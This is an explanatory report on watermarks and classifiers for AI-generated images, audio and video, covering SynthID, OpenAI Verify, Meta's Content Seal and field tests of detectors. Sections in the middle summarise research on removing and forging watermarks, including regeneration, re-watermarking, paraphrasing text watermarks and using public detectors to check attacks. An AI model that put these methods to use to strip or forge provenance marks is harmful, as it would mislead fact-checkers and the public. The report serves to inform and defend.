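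Audio watermarks are small changes to a recording's loudness, timing or mix of frequencies. Compression, background noise and changes of format can damage them, and so can playing a clip through a speaker and recording it on another phone. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 22 audio watermarking schemes and tested nine that had public code. They applied 22 kinds of distortion, in 109 settings, to speech and music. None of the nine survived every distortion, and none had been shown to survive re-recording. Many of the distortions were deliberate attempts at removal, so the overall result overstates the danger from ordinary sharing. But re-recording is common online, for example when somebody films a television or another phone. The study didn't include SynthID, which according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026)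 had marked 60,000 years' worth of audio by May 2026.

### From Google's mark to OpenAI and Meta

Google announced SynthID in August 2023. By October 2025, when the *SynthID-Image* paper came out, it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. In May 2026, Google put the total at more than 100 billion images and videos.

SynthID became more useful to investigators on 19 May 2026, when OpenAI adopted it for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company also kept its Content Credentials so the two could reinforce each other. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio on 31 July.

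On the same day in May, OpenAI previewed a public checker, often called OpenAI Verify. It looks for Content Credentials and SynthID separately, so it can find one without the other. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive about whether OpenAI's tools made the image. By December 2026, the checker accepted images, audio files and PDFs, but not video.

In July 2026, Meta began adding its own watermark, Content Seal, to every picture from its new generator, Muse Image. It released a preview of a detector at the same time. *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Meta's claim that the watermark survives when users have "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted" an image.

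### Tests outside the laboratory

Reuters journalists tested Meta's claim within days by generating 40 pictures with Muse Image and running them through Meta's detector, which recognised all of them (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*). When they cropped the pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 22 of the 40 (55%). Because the sample is small, the true miss rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 70%.

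Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. But people often crop pictures this much on social media to make them fit, without meaning to hide anything. Trimming a widescreen picture to a square leaves 56% of its area, and trimming it to fit an upright phone screen leaves 32%.

SynthID has done better in at least one prominent case. In July 2026, a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely online, and the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark was still readable after users had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms. In the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, Google's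 and OpenAI's tools could still read their marks after platforms had processed the files. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) also rates SynthID's durability favourably, though the headline adds that it "doesn't solve AI misinformation".

One successful detection doesn't show how often detection works, and journalists are more likely to write about a watermark that exposed a famous fake than about one that a detector failed to find. EBU Spotlight (2026), a guide to detectors from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Google's tool missed the SynthID watermark in a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. Unlike a screenshot, such a photo adds glare, a new angle and the pattern of the screen's own pixels.

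A detector can also give the wrong answer when the mark is intact. For months, the easiest way to check for SynthID was to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a picture of a crying woman that the White House had posted on X, and got contradictory answers about whether it contained SynthID. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini failed to report the watermark in a marked video after checking an unmarked image in the same chat. The fact-checkers suspected that the chatbot was mixing up the detector's results for the two files, and recommended starting a new chat for each file.

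False positives have occurred too. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Their denials don't prove that the detector was wrong, since they may not have known whether the images had been edited earlier. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were mistaken. Google can correct the detector quickly, but a flaw in the encoder is harder to fix because billions of images already carry its marks.

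In August 2026, as laws in California and the European Union began to require public detectors, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, carried out the broadest field test. They looked for detectors at 13 companies and ran 243 tests. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and makers of AI voices, music and avatars. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own company's tool.

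The other five detectors in the census therefore each missed at least one image, and possibly many. A miss doesn't always mean that the watermark was fragile, because a company may not have added one to every product. In either case, an investigator finds no watermark. The 99.98% in Google's benchmark applies to pictures that researchers knew were marked, while someone checking a viral image doesn't know whether it ever had a mark.

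### Why a negative result covers only one company's tools

A detector recognises only the signal it learned during training. Meta's detector learned the patterns that Content Seal adds, and to that detector a SynthID mark is just more variation in the pixels. It should therefore return "not detected" for a Google image as readily as for an unmarked photograph. The main public detectors divide the field like this:

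| Detector | Signals it looks for | Files it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID site | SynthID marks from Google and some partners | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI Verify | OpenAI's SynthID marks and Content Credentials | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Meta's detector | Content Seal marks from Meta's tools | Images, video, audio |
| TikTok's detector | Watermarks and C2PA metadata from ByteDance tools | Images, video |

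One company's checker may not recognize another company's images, even if both use the same watermark. OpenAI Verify looks for OpenAI's SynthID marks, so it won't confirm a picture from Gemini. Gowal and colleagues explain that customers who share a SynthID system need different payloads to tell their content apart, which is presumably how the tool separates the two. Google's own checkers also differ in what they cover. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes the SynthID check in the Gemini app as covering Google's models specifically, whereas Google's public SynthID site also reads its partners' marks.

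If an investigator is trying to decide whether an image is a real photograph or came from Midjourney, a negative result from Meta's detector doesn't help. The detector would almost certainly find nothing in either case.

The same negative result is also evidence that the image did not come from Meta's tools, but perhaps not strong evidence. Suppose the investigator initially thinks a heavily cropped image is equally likely to be from Muse Image or a real photograph. If the detector misses 55% of Muse images after such crops and almost never flags a real photograph, a negative result lowers the probability that the image is from Muse Image from 50% to 0.55 / (0.55 + 1), or about 35%. A negative result on an uncropped image would be much stronger evidence against Muse Image, since the detector found all 40 originals.

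Whether an AI-generated image contains a watermark also depends on when it was made. In June 2025, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025), in *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, gave ChatGPT as an example of a service whose output Google's detector was not designed to catch. ChatGPT's images have contained SynthID since May 2026, but older images without it still circulate. If a detector finds nothing in an undated image, an earlier version of the same company's tool could still have made it.

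TikTok's detector would be the obvious one to try on the video of the ship and the wave, because the classifier tentatively linked the clip to a ByteDance model. According to EBU Spotlight, the detector covers TikTok and several other ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut and the AI generator Dreamina. A positive result would be much stronger evidence of that link than the classifier's result. A negative result would leave the question open, because the clip was already online in March 2026 and TikTok warns that its detector can miss content made before the company introduced the signals it looks for.

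## Can someone deliberately remove or forge a watermark?

Compression and cropping damage a watermark by accident, but an attacker can look for changes that destroy it while leaving the picture intact. Researchers have removed many invisible watermarks this way, and have also added forged ones to pictures that no AI made. One proof shows that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand a determined attacker, but it doesn't establish what resources an attack requires or how many people would attempt one.

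### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes strong watermarks from weak ones. An attacker with limited computing power can't erase a strong watermark without seriously spoiling the output. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as small edits. The paper proves that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker has two abilities, even if the attacker knows neither the secret key nor the watermarking method.

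An attacker who asks a generator for a picture of a flooded city can replace the marked result with any unmarked picture that fits the request equally well. Let *x* be the request, *y* the marked picture and *Q*(*x*, *y*) a score from 0 to 1 for how well the picture fits the request. The attacker succeeds by finding another picture *y*′ that scores at least as high as *y* and in which the detector finds no mark.

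The attacker must first be able to tell whether a candidate picture is as good as the original. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that checking an output is usually no harder than producing it. In 2023, the assumption was easier to satisfy for text than for images, but they expected it to become easier for both as models improved.

The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that have some minimum chance of preserving quality. Most changes can lower the quality, since the attacker can discard those. But a long series of successful changes must be able to lead from the original to any other good answer, so that the attacker doesn't get stuck near the original.

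An attacker with both abilities can keep making random changes to the picture and reject any that lower its quality. After enough changes, the picture hardly depends on the secret key, so the chance that the detector still reports a mark is roughly its false positive rate. If that rate is low, the attacker will almost certainly end up with a picture that the detector treats as unmarked.

The premise about small changes is the easier one to dispute. It fails if a request has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations. Zhang and colleagues reply that nobody could watermark such an answer anyway, because a watermark works by favouring some good answers over others. The premise would also fail if good pictures formed separate clusters, with no path of small, acceptable changes between them. The theorem assumes that this doesn't happen, and experiments are needed to test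 that assumption for a particular image generator.

The theorem is also little help in estimating how much computing an attack would take. The number of steps depends on how quickly the random changes lead away from the original, and an attack that counts as efficient in theory could still need a lot. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) describes the attack's significance as primarily theoretical, and Ateniese helped prove the theorem. The attack may also produce a noticeably different picture, which is no use to someone who needs a particular face or room to stay the same.

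The theorem also does not show that ordinary users will remove watermarks. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks can still make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce and help trace exact copies.

### Text as a comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack mainly on text. It pushed three text watermarks below the usual detection threshold, with only a slight loss of quality according to GPT-4.

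Paraphrasing is a simpler way to attack a text watermark. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, used a small language model to paraphrase passages watermarked with three methods. They kept the 846 results that stayed close to the original meaning. The detector had found the watermark before paraphrasing in 200 of these runs, and it no longer found it afterward in 199 of them.

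Paraphrasing made almost all of the watermarks undetectable, but they were weak to begin with. The detectors missed between 70% and 83% of the marked passages before any paraphrasing. The 200 runs also came from only 20 passages, and one of the watermarking methods was an open-source version of SynthID's text watermark, not the system that Google runs.

A text watermark is in the choice of words, so paraphrasing can remove most of it in one step while keeping the meaning. The closest equivalent for a picture is having an AI model redraw it.

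### Regeneration, 2023 to 2024

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* that adding random noise to a picture and then reconstructing it with an AI model removes pixel-level watermarks, which are small changes to a finished picture. The proof depends on these changes being small enough to be invisible. Noise can therefore drown them out, and the model then restores most of what a person would notice. In tests on four watermarking schemes, these attacks left fewer detectable marks and better pictures than earlier ones.

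Zhao and colleagues suggested that designers instead use marks that may alter the picture more but keep its meaning. SynthID's image watermark, which Google announced two months later, is also a small change to a finished picture, so the proof is relevant to it in principle. However, the proof doesn't show how much an attack would damage the picture.

Researchers at the University of Maryland reached a similar conclusion. TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* quotes computer scientist Soheil Feizi as saying "There's no hope" for the invisible marks his team tested.

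In 2024, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a competition to remove invisible watermarks. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, the winning system used regeneration to strip several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high. Even without the secret key, competitors who knew which watermarking method they faced removed marks more effectively than those who didn't.

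### Pixel-level and generator-level marks

Researchers have found that an attacker may not need a sophisticated method. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) tested whether adding a second watermark would suppress the first. They applied each of six watermarks on top of each of eight, using two sets of images, for a total of 96 combinations. They assumed a casual attacker who has only a published watermarking program and knows nothing about keys or detectors.

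Pixel-level marks were often most vulnerable to a second watermark added with the same method. For three of the six schemes that apply a pixel-level or similar mark after generation, this second watermark reduced detection almost to zero, with less than half the visible damage of the strongest regeneration attacks. For two schemes, the detector still found at least half of the marks whichever second watermark was added. The study also tested two generator-level marks, which are built into the process that creates the picture. Only one of the six second watermarks removed both of these almost completely.

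An attacker might not know which watermarking method a company used, so Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify it from the picture alone. The classifier was right 88% to 95% of the time, but it only had to choose among the eight methods it had seen in training, which did not include SynthID. The second watermark that did the most damage to the first often came from the same method, so a company can prevent casual attackers from adding one by keeping its encoder private.

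A smaller comparison by two high-school students, Yu and Wei (2026), in *The Orthogonal Vulnerabilities of Generative AI Watermarks*, suggests that the two designs have different weaknesses. They tested one older scheme of each type and counted how often a change defeated the mark while the picture still showed recognisably the same thing:

| Change to the picture | Pixel-level mark defeated | Generator-level mark defeated |
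|---|---|---|
| AI redraws the whole picture | 67% | 18% |
| AI replaces part of it | 67% | 10% |
| Cropping | 23% | 43% |
| Brightening | 22% | 0% |

Redrawing replaces the fine detail that contains a pixel-level mark. The generator-level mark in this test affected the picture's overall structure, which redrawing mostly preserved. But its detector needed the picture to be correctly aligned, and cropping disturbed the alignment.

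The exact figures shouldn't be taken as general rates. Yu and Wei measured the survival of the two marks differently, so comparing changes within a column is safer than comparing the columns. They suggest combining both kinds of mark, but expect the signals to interfere if designers simply layer one over the other.

### The dispute over SynthID

In April 2026, a pseudonymous software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID. The developer said they could strip the mark from AI images and insert it into other pictures, according to Weatherbed (2026) in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*. The developer also published code, according to AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered*.

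Google denied the claim. "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks," a spokesperson, Myriam Khan, told The Verge. The word "systematically" means the denial does not rule out occasional success. Weatherbed's article concluded, "Kind of, but not really." The news site AIChief, which had not independently verified the project, similarly reported that SynthID did not seem to have been broken badly enough for novices to remove or insert marks casually.

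*MarkNull*, a paper from August 2026, separately reports attacks on 20 marked images from Imagen 3, one of Google's generators. SynthID withstood one type of attack and failed badly against more advanced ones. The sample is small, and the researchers had to ask Gemini whether the mark was still there, a method that had given other users contradictory answers. But errors by the chatbot wouldn't easily explain why SynthID withstood one type of attack and not the others. The test therefore suggests that experts can remove SynthID from at least some images. It is not evidence that the developer's code works, or that anyone can insert the mark.

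### What removal leaves behind

Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as ordinary, so evading the watermark detector isn't enough. Goonatilake and Ateniese argue that a removal attack should also leave no recognisable trace. They trained a separate classifier to recognise images altered by each of six recent attacks. With the classifiers set to wrongly flag about 1% of clean images, each caught at least 99% of the attacked images. A single classifier trained on all six attacks caught 97.6%.

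They also examined 750 images produced by five of the attacks. For each one, they checked whether the watermark was gone, whether the picture was still close to the original and whether the classifier had missed the attack. Only one image met all three conditions.

An attacker who knows about such a classifier can try to fool it. When the researchers tried this with one of the attacks, the original classifier missed almost all the altered images. But a new classifier trained on these images separated them perfectly from clean ones.

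This is good evidence that current removal methods leave traces, but investigators can't yet rely on those traces. Each classifier was trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect, and the study doesn't show that it would detect an unfamiliar one. The false positive rate is also far too high for routine screening, since a platform that checked 100 million clean images would wrongly flag about a million of them. And a trace of removal shows only that someone processed the picture in a suspicious way, not which company's tool made it.

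Such traces aren't inevitable either. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under idealised assumptions, an attacker could keep a picture's content and replace its remaining detail so naturally that the result would be statistically identical to a clean image. In practice, it is difficult to generate suitable detail without damaging the picture.

A picture may also be recognisable as AI-made without its watermark. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, Gemini still recognised all of its own test images after the researchers removed the visible logo and neutralised SynthID. They attributed this to structural flaws in the pictures, which the removal process had probably made more obvious. A more careful removal method might not have this side effect.

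### Is raising the cost enough?

Gowal and colleagues at Google write that perfect security is impossible and that they focused on making the main attacks on SynthID as difficult and expensive as possible. The developer who claimed to have broken SynthID described its purpose similarly, as an attempt to "raise the cost of misuse high enough that most people don't bother".

Much of the benefit of watermarking comes from cases where no one tries to remove the mark. Experts know of removal methods, but whoever circulated the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell, for example, had evidently not used an effective one.

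But attacks can quickly become easier. One expert can turn a difficult method into a program that others run without understanding it, and the casual attacker in the re-watermarking study needed only existing software. Attackers can also keep improving their methods after defenders have released a picture and committed to its mark. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* finds that protective signals in images most often fail against opponents who know about them and adapt, and that researchers have tested most such signals only against weaker opponents.

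Watermarks are most useful against careless or casual deception. The people behind a well-funded disinformation campaign have both the motive and the means to remove them, so investigators should give a negative result less weight in such cases.

### Why forgery may do more harm

Forging a watermark means putting a generator's mark on content that the generator didn't make. Someone might mark a genuine photograph of police violence so that a detector reports it as AI-made, or put one company's mark on an offensive picture from another company's generator. Feizi's team was able to add marks to human-made images in its tests. In the study by Bulychev and colleagues, the second watermarks also remained readable, so whoever marked a picture last could plausibly claim to have made it.

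Removing a watermark leaves an investigator without evidence, which is already the usual situation with a viral picture, but forging one creates false evidence that investigators have good reason to trust. In the 48-bit example, a positive result is about 560,000 times as likely for a marked picture with moderate damage as for an unmarked one, but that calculation covers only accidental matches. If forgers had marked just one in every thousand of the real photographs that investigators check, the ratio would fall to about 950. The chance of forgery could be much higher than one in a thousand for a politically explosive photograph.

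Full Fact reported that Google's detector had flagged five politicians' images, apparently in error and not because of forged watermarks. The people who posted the images still had to dispute a technical finding that they had used AI. A forger could deliberately put an opponent in the same position, and updating the detector might not help, because it would be correctly reading a mark that shouldn't be there.

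Protecting against removal can make forgery easier. A lower detection threshold catches more damaged marks, but it also accepts less accurate forgeries. If the 48-bit detector required 36 matches instead of 40, a forger could get 12 bits wrong instead of 8 and still succeed.

*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this trade-off. Like Gaussian Shading, it puts the mark in the generator's starting noise and estimates that noise to check a picture. But each customer has a separate secret key, which also steers the early steps of generation. Removal and forgery push the estimate away from the expected noise in opposite directions, so the system can tell them apart. Across 12 attacks, it determined ownership correctly 98.4% of the time on average.

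The designers ran these tests themselves, and other researchers may find attacks that they did not try. The system is also meant for copyright disputes, in which the owner supplies a key. A fact-checker with an anonymous viral picture has no key, and a company that tried every customer's key on it would increase the risk of an accidental match.

Another defence is for the company to keep a register of the pictures it has issued. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (November 2026) describes a design in which the issuer controls both a secret key and a register, and a picture counts as newly issued only if the issuer has authenticated it. The researchers tested the design against forgers who copied part or all of a genuine mark onto pictures the issuer had never released. A register gives the verifier something to check besides the mark, but the issuer has to maintain it and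 keep the key safe.

### How a public detector helps an attacker

An attacker without a detector has to guess when the mark is gone, and may stop while it is still readable or continue and damage the picture needlessly. A public detector lets the attacker check each attempt. It also lets a forger confirm that a false mark will be accepted. *MarkNull* didn't have access to Google's detection code, so it measured its success with the check that Gemini offers to any user.

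Repeated queries can also reveal how a detector makes its decisions. With enough answers, an attacker may be able to train an imitation of the detector and practise on it without the company noticing. A numerical score reveals more than a yes or no because it shows whether a failed attempt came close.

Google initially avoided much of this risk by limiting its verification service to trusted testers, as it was still doing in October 2025. A year later, it opened its checking site to everyone. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the detector would soon cover Apple's models as well. Wider adoption lets investigators check more companies' pictures in one place, but a successful attack on SynthID could affect all those companies.

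Closing the detectors again would make the marks useless to most of the people who need them, including journalists and anyone wrongly accused of posting a fake. Gowal and colleagues instead discuss limiting how many queries a detector accepts per second. Researchers are also seeking watermarks that stay secure when attackers can query the detector, as in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026). Any proof of such security has to restrict attackers in a way that the impossibility theorem does not, for example by limiting how much they may change the picture.

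Limits on detector queries work best against someone who wants to study the detector in detail or automatically remove watermarks from thousands of pictures. They do much less to stop someone with a single picture, who may need only a few queries.

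## Can classifiers identify synthetic media when no mark is left?

When a picture has no watermark or manifest, the generator may still have left unintended traces in it, and a detection classifier looks for these. Its accuracy depends on which traces it has learned to recognise and how many of them remain in the copy.

### How a classifier learns

Engineers train a classifier on a large collection of items already labeled as authentic or synthetic. A neural network gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network so that synthetic items score closer to 1 and authentic items closer to 0. The finished classifier reports a new item as AI-generated if its score is above a threshold, often 0.5.

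The engineers don't tell the network which features matter, so it may learn an accidental difference between the authentic and generated items in its training data. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes early research in which the two groups were in different file formats. Models could score well by recognising the effects of each format's compression, without learning to detect signs of AI generation. Such a model may fail once a platform converts every upload to the same format.

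A score of 81% means an 81% chance that the item is synthetic only if the toolmaker has calibrated the scores by adjusting them to match how often similar items turn out to be synthetic.

Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for labelling an item synthetic, a classifier can have a good AUC and still make many mistakes at the threshold used in practice.

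### Which traces it uses

Some classifiers analyse a picture's frequency patterns by breaking it down into waves, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for fine detail. Many generators work on a small internal version of a picture and then enlarge it, which can leave regular high-frequency patterns that a camera wouldn't produce.

Other classifiers examine noise statistics, because the characteristic grain from a camera's sensor differs from the residue a generator leaves. A related method uses a generative model to try to reconstruct the item, then measures the error. Such models often reproduce synthetic content more accurately than authentic content, so a small error suggests that the item is synthetic.

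In a video, a classifier can also look for inconsistencies over time. It may estimate how objects move between two frames, shift the first frame accordingly and measure what still doesn't match the second. Real and generated videos tend to leave different mismatches.

Multimodal models, which process both images and text, can also judge whether a scene makes sense. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on a fake picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire. One model, Kimi, rejected it partly because the real sign had survived the fire. A GPT model accepted it as real because the lighting and terrain looked right.

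### What repeated compression does

Compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including many of the traces a classifier uses. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, measured the effect on 18 detectors. They assembled 10,000 videos, about 70% of them synthetic or altered with AI. They then re-encoded each video between one and 20 times, using settings measured from six platforms, including TikTok, WhatsApp and X. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of authentic videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes.

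To find out why, they ran some of the detectors on an older benchmark and on their own videos before and after re-encoding. The table gives the AUC of three detectors that use different kinds of evidence:

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Older benchmark | New videos, before re-encoding | New videos, after five re-encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Frequency patterns | 0.98 | 0.93 | About 0.5 |
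| Skyra-RL | Visible flaws and meaning | 0.74 | 0.63 | About 0.57 |
| D3 | Changes between frames | About 0.69 | About 0.69 | About 0.69 |

WaveRep performed well on new generators and subjects, but no better than chance after re-encoding. Skyra-RL's performance dropped more on the new material than after re-encoding. D3 was equally mediocre in all of these conditions.

Many copies may go through fewer than five re-encodings, and 40% of the videos in the main test went through only one. But other researchers found similar drops in detection. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested models fine-tuned to detect AI video. On average, the models caught 46.0% of fakes before simulated sharing on social media and 1.4% after. For images, *TextRich* (2026) reports that JPEG compression reduced its best detector's catch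 rate to almost zero on text-heavy pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

Some new detectors hold up much better. The image detector in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) kept an average AUC of about 0.96 after three simulated reposts. Compression initially shifted the scores of authentic images, so the detector's designers measured that shift and corrected for it. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports an average AUC above 0.92 after one strong re-encoding. These results show that compression can leave useful traces, and Montibeller and colleagues had already found that further training on shared videos helps. But the designers tested their own detectors, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee few false alarms at a fixed threshold.

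Copies of the same picture can also get different scores. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a detector on every available copy and giving less weight to scores from degraded ones. The researchers collected 9,646 online copies of 162 viral images, 87 real and 75 fake. Across several detectors, their method improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on real and fake images) by around 8% over a plain average of the scores. The oldest or largest copy isn't necessarily the least damaged, so an investigator who finds several has reason to test more than that one.

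### Small files, new generators and partial edits

A small image has fewer pixels in which a classifier can find a pattern, and shrinking a large image blurs its fine detail. Yu and colleagues trained two versions of the same detector, one for images 336 pixels wide and one for images 518 pixels wide. The 518-pixel version caught slightly more fakes (22.8% compared with 20.5%), but its false positive rate was much lower (1.7% compared with 8.6%).

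Videos can lose frames as well as pixels. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) describes a motion-based measure whose AUC fell from 0.84 at 30 frames per second to 0.50, no better than chance, at 10. The pilot used only 32 pairs of videos, but the result is plausible because objects move further between frames at lower frame rates, which makes their motion harder to estimate.

Classifiers can miss media from new generators even in high-quality files, because these generators may not leave the traces that the classifiers learned from older ones. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six existing models on images posted on X between 2023 and 2025. One specialised detector, RINE, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Google's multimodal model Gemma 3 fell from 82% to 62%. False positive rates stayed fairly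 stable, so the tools mainly became worse at catching fakes.

Partial edits are hard to detect because most of the picture is still authentic. Yu and colleagues paired 20 AI-edited photographs with the originals. In 17 pairs, most of the 24 models they tested accepted both versions as authentic. In one case, somebody had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. No model correctly distinguished that edited photograph from the original.

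Authentic footage can also resemble synthetic footage. Liu and colleagues included real videos with common camera faults, such as a lens hunting for focus or grain from low light. D3's false positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on these than on ordinary real videos. Multimodal detectors missed fake footage of war, crime and disasters more often than other fakes. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because real footage of such events is also chaotic and poor in quality.

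### Tests on media from real platforms

Tests on simulated copies help explain why classifiers fail, but tests on items people actually shared better show how often they fail. Deepfake-Eval-2024, an early benchmark of the second kind, used deepfakes people shared in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report that the best commercial tool reached 82% accuracy on the benchmark, and that a simple open model reached 81% after they tuned it better.

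Both error rates can be given for several newer tests. Chrysidis and colleagues used 10,866 AI images from X and an equal number of authentic images that users had posted with misleading captions. Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested commercial tools on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes. They didn't list the tools' false positive rates, so the rates below are calculated from their other figures.

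| Test | Tool | Synthetic items missed | Authentic items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, images | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 1.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, images | B-Free | 64% | 3.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, images | FakeVLM | 34% | 50% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, images | GPT-5-mini | 45% | 15% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, images | B-Free | 47% | 28% |
| Lin and colleagues, images | Reality Defender | 6% | 4 of 32 |
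| Lin and colleagues, images | Hive | 19% | 1 of 32 |
| Lin and colleagues, videos | Hive | 66% | 3 of 32 |
| Lin and colleagues, videos | AI or Not | 17% | 19 of 32 |

The commercial tools did much better on images than the free detectors did in the other tests, but the tests used different images, and each of Lin and colleagues' collections included only about 32 authentic items. The commercial tools did much worse on video. Hive missed two-thirds of the fakes, and AI or Not caught most of them but flagged more than half of the real videos. Lin and colleagues interpret Hive's 66% as a tendency to call real videos fake, but their accuracy figures are consistent only with a tendency to miss fakes.

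B-Free's false positive rate was nine times as high on the images from X as on Yu and colleagues' photographs. Wrong labels in the X collection may explain part of the difference. Software assigned the labels from users' notes and the posts themselves, and a manual check confirmed about nine in ten. Professional photographs may also be easier to recognise as authentic than images that have circulated on X. Either way, a toolmaker's false positive rate may not apply to the material an investigator has.

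The multimodal models may also have done better because some of the images had been online long enough to appear in their training data, and because posts often include clues outside the picture. Yu and colleagues tested 126 fakes both as users had posted them and with the surrounding text cropped away. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 62% of the posted versions and 34% of the cropped ones. In one case, it rejected a picture as fake because of a visible Sora watermark, but accepted the same picture as real after the crop removed the mark.

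### What newsrooms and human rights groups found

The New York Times tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in early 2026, running over 1,000 scans of images, video, music and speech. Thompson reports in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* that many tools identified a simple ChatGPT image of two people laughing as AI-generated, though ChatGPT itself did not. More tools struggled with an image of a fictional seaside port, perhaps because some detectors train mostly on faces. Few could analyse video, and those that could had mixed results.

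Overall, the tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones. Most failed to detect AI alterations to real photographs, including one that the White House had posted of a woman arrested in Minneapolis. Seven tools could check audio, and the best two recognised AI voices and music even after heavy alteration. Thompson's article doesn't give error rates for each tool, so it is better evidence about which kinds of content are hard to classify than about which tool to buy.

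The human rights organisation WITNESS handles difficult cases through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which has connected journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups with forensic experts since March 2023. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* states that 36% of the cases the force analysed gave no reliable result, because of factors such as poor media quality and unrepresentative training data.

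anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, the underlying report, describe some of these difficulties. A video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor in quality for the tools to work. Loud music obscured possible traces in a recording attributed to the president of Georgia. The tools also couldn't reach a conclusion about a walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan, because they had not trained on radio conversations, which often use different sound frequencies.

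Language and skin colour can also affect detection. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) reports that some tools couldn't analyse a Cambodian recording because they didn't support Khmer. For a video of a Ghanaian politician, compression and the man's darker skin contributed to an uncertain result. Experts who examined the training data of popular detectors found mostly white faces.

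The 36% comes from items that people sent to the force because they couldn't resolve them themselves. Easy cases are probably rare among these, so the figure isn't an error rate for classifiers in general. It also counts inconclusive results, which are less harmful than wrong ones. In a Mexican case, journalists uploaded an original photograph and a manipulated version to several public detectors. The tools disagreed, and one flagged the original as manipulated. The force's experts used better tools to establish which picture was fake.

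### NVIDIA's video detector

In April 2026, NVIDIA released Synthetic Video Detector, a classifier meant mainly for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators. According to NVIDIA, the software splits a video into frames, runs them through two vision models and combines the results into a single probability for the whole video. It also gives a score for each frame, which can help an editor find the suspicious part of a clip.

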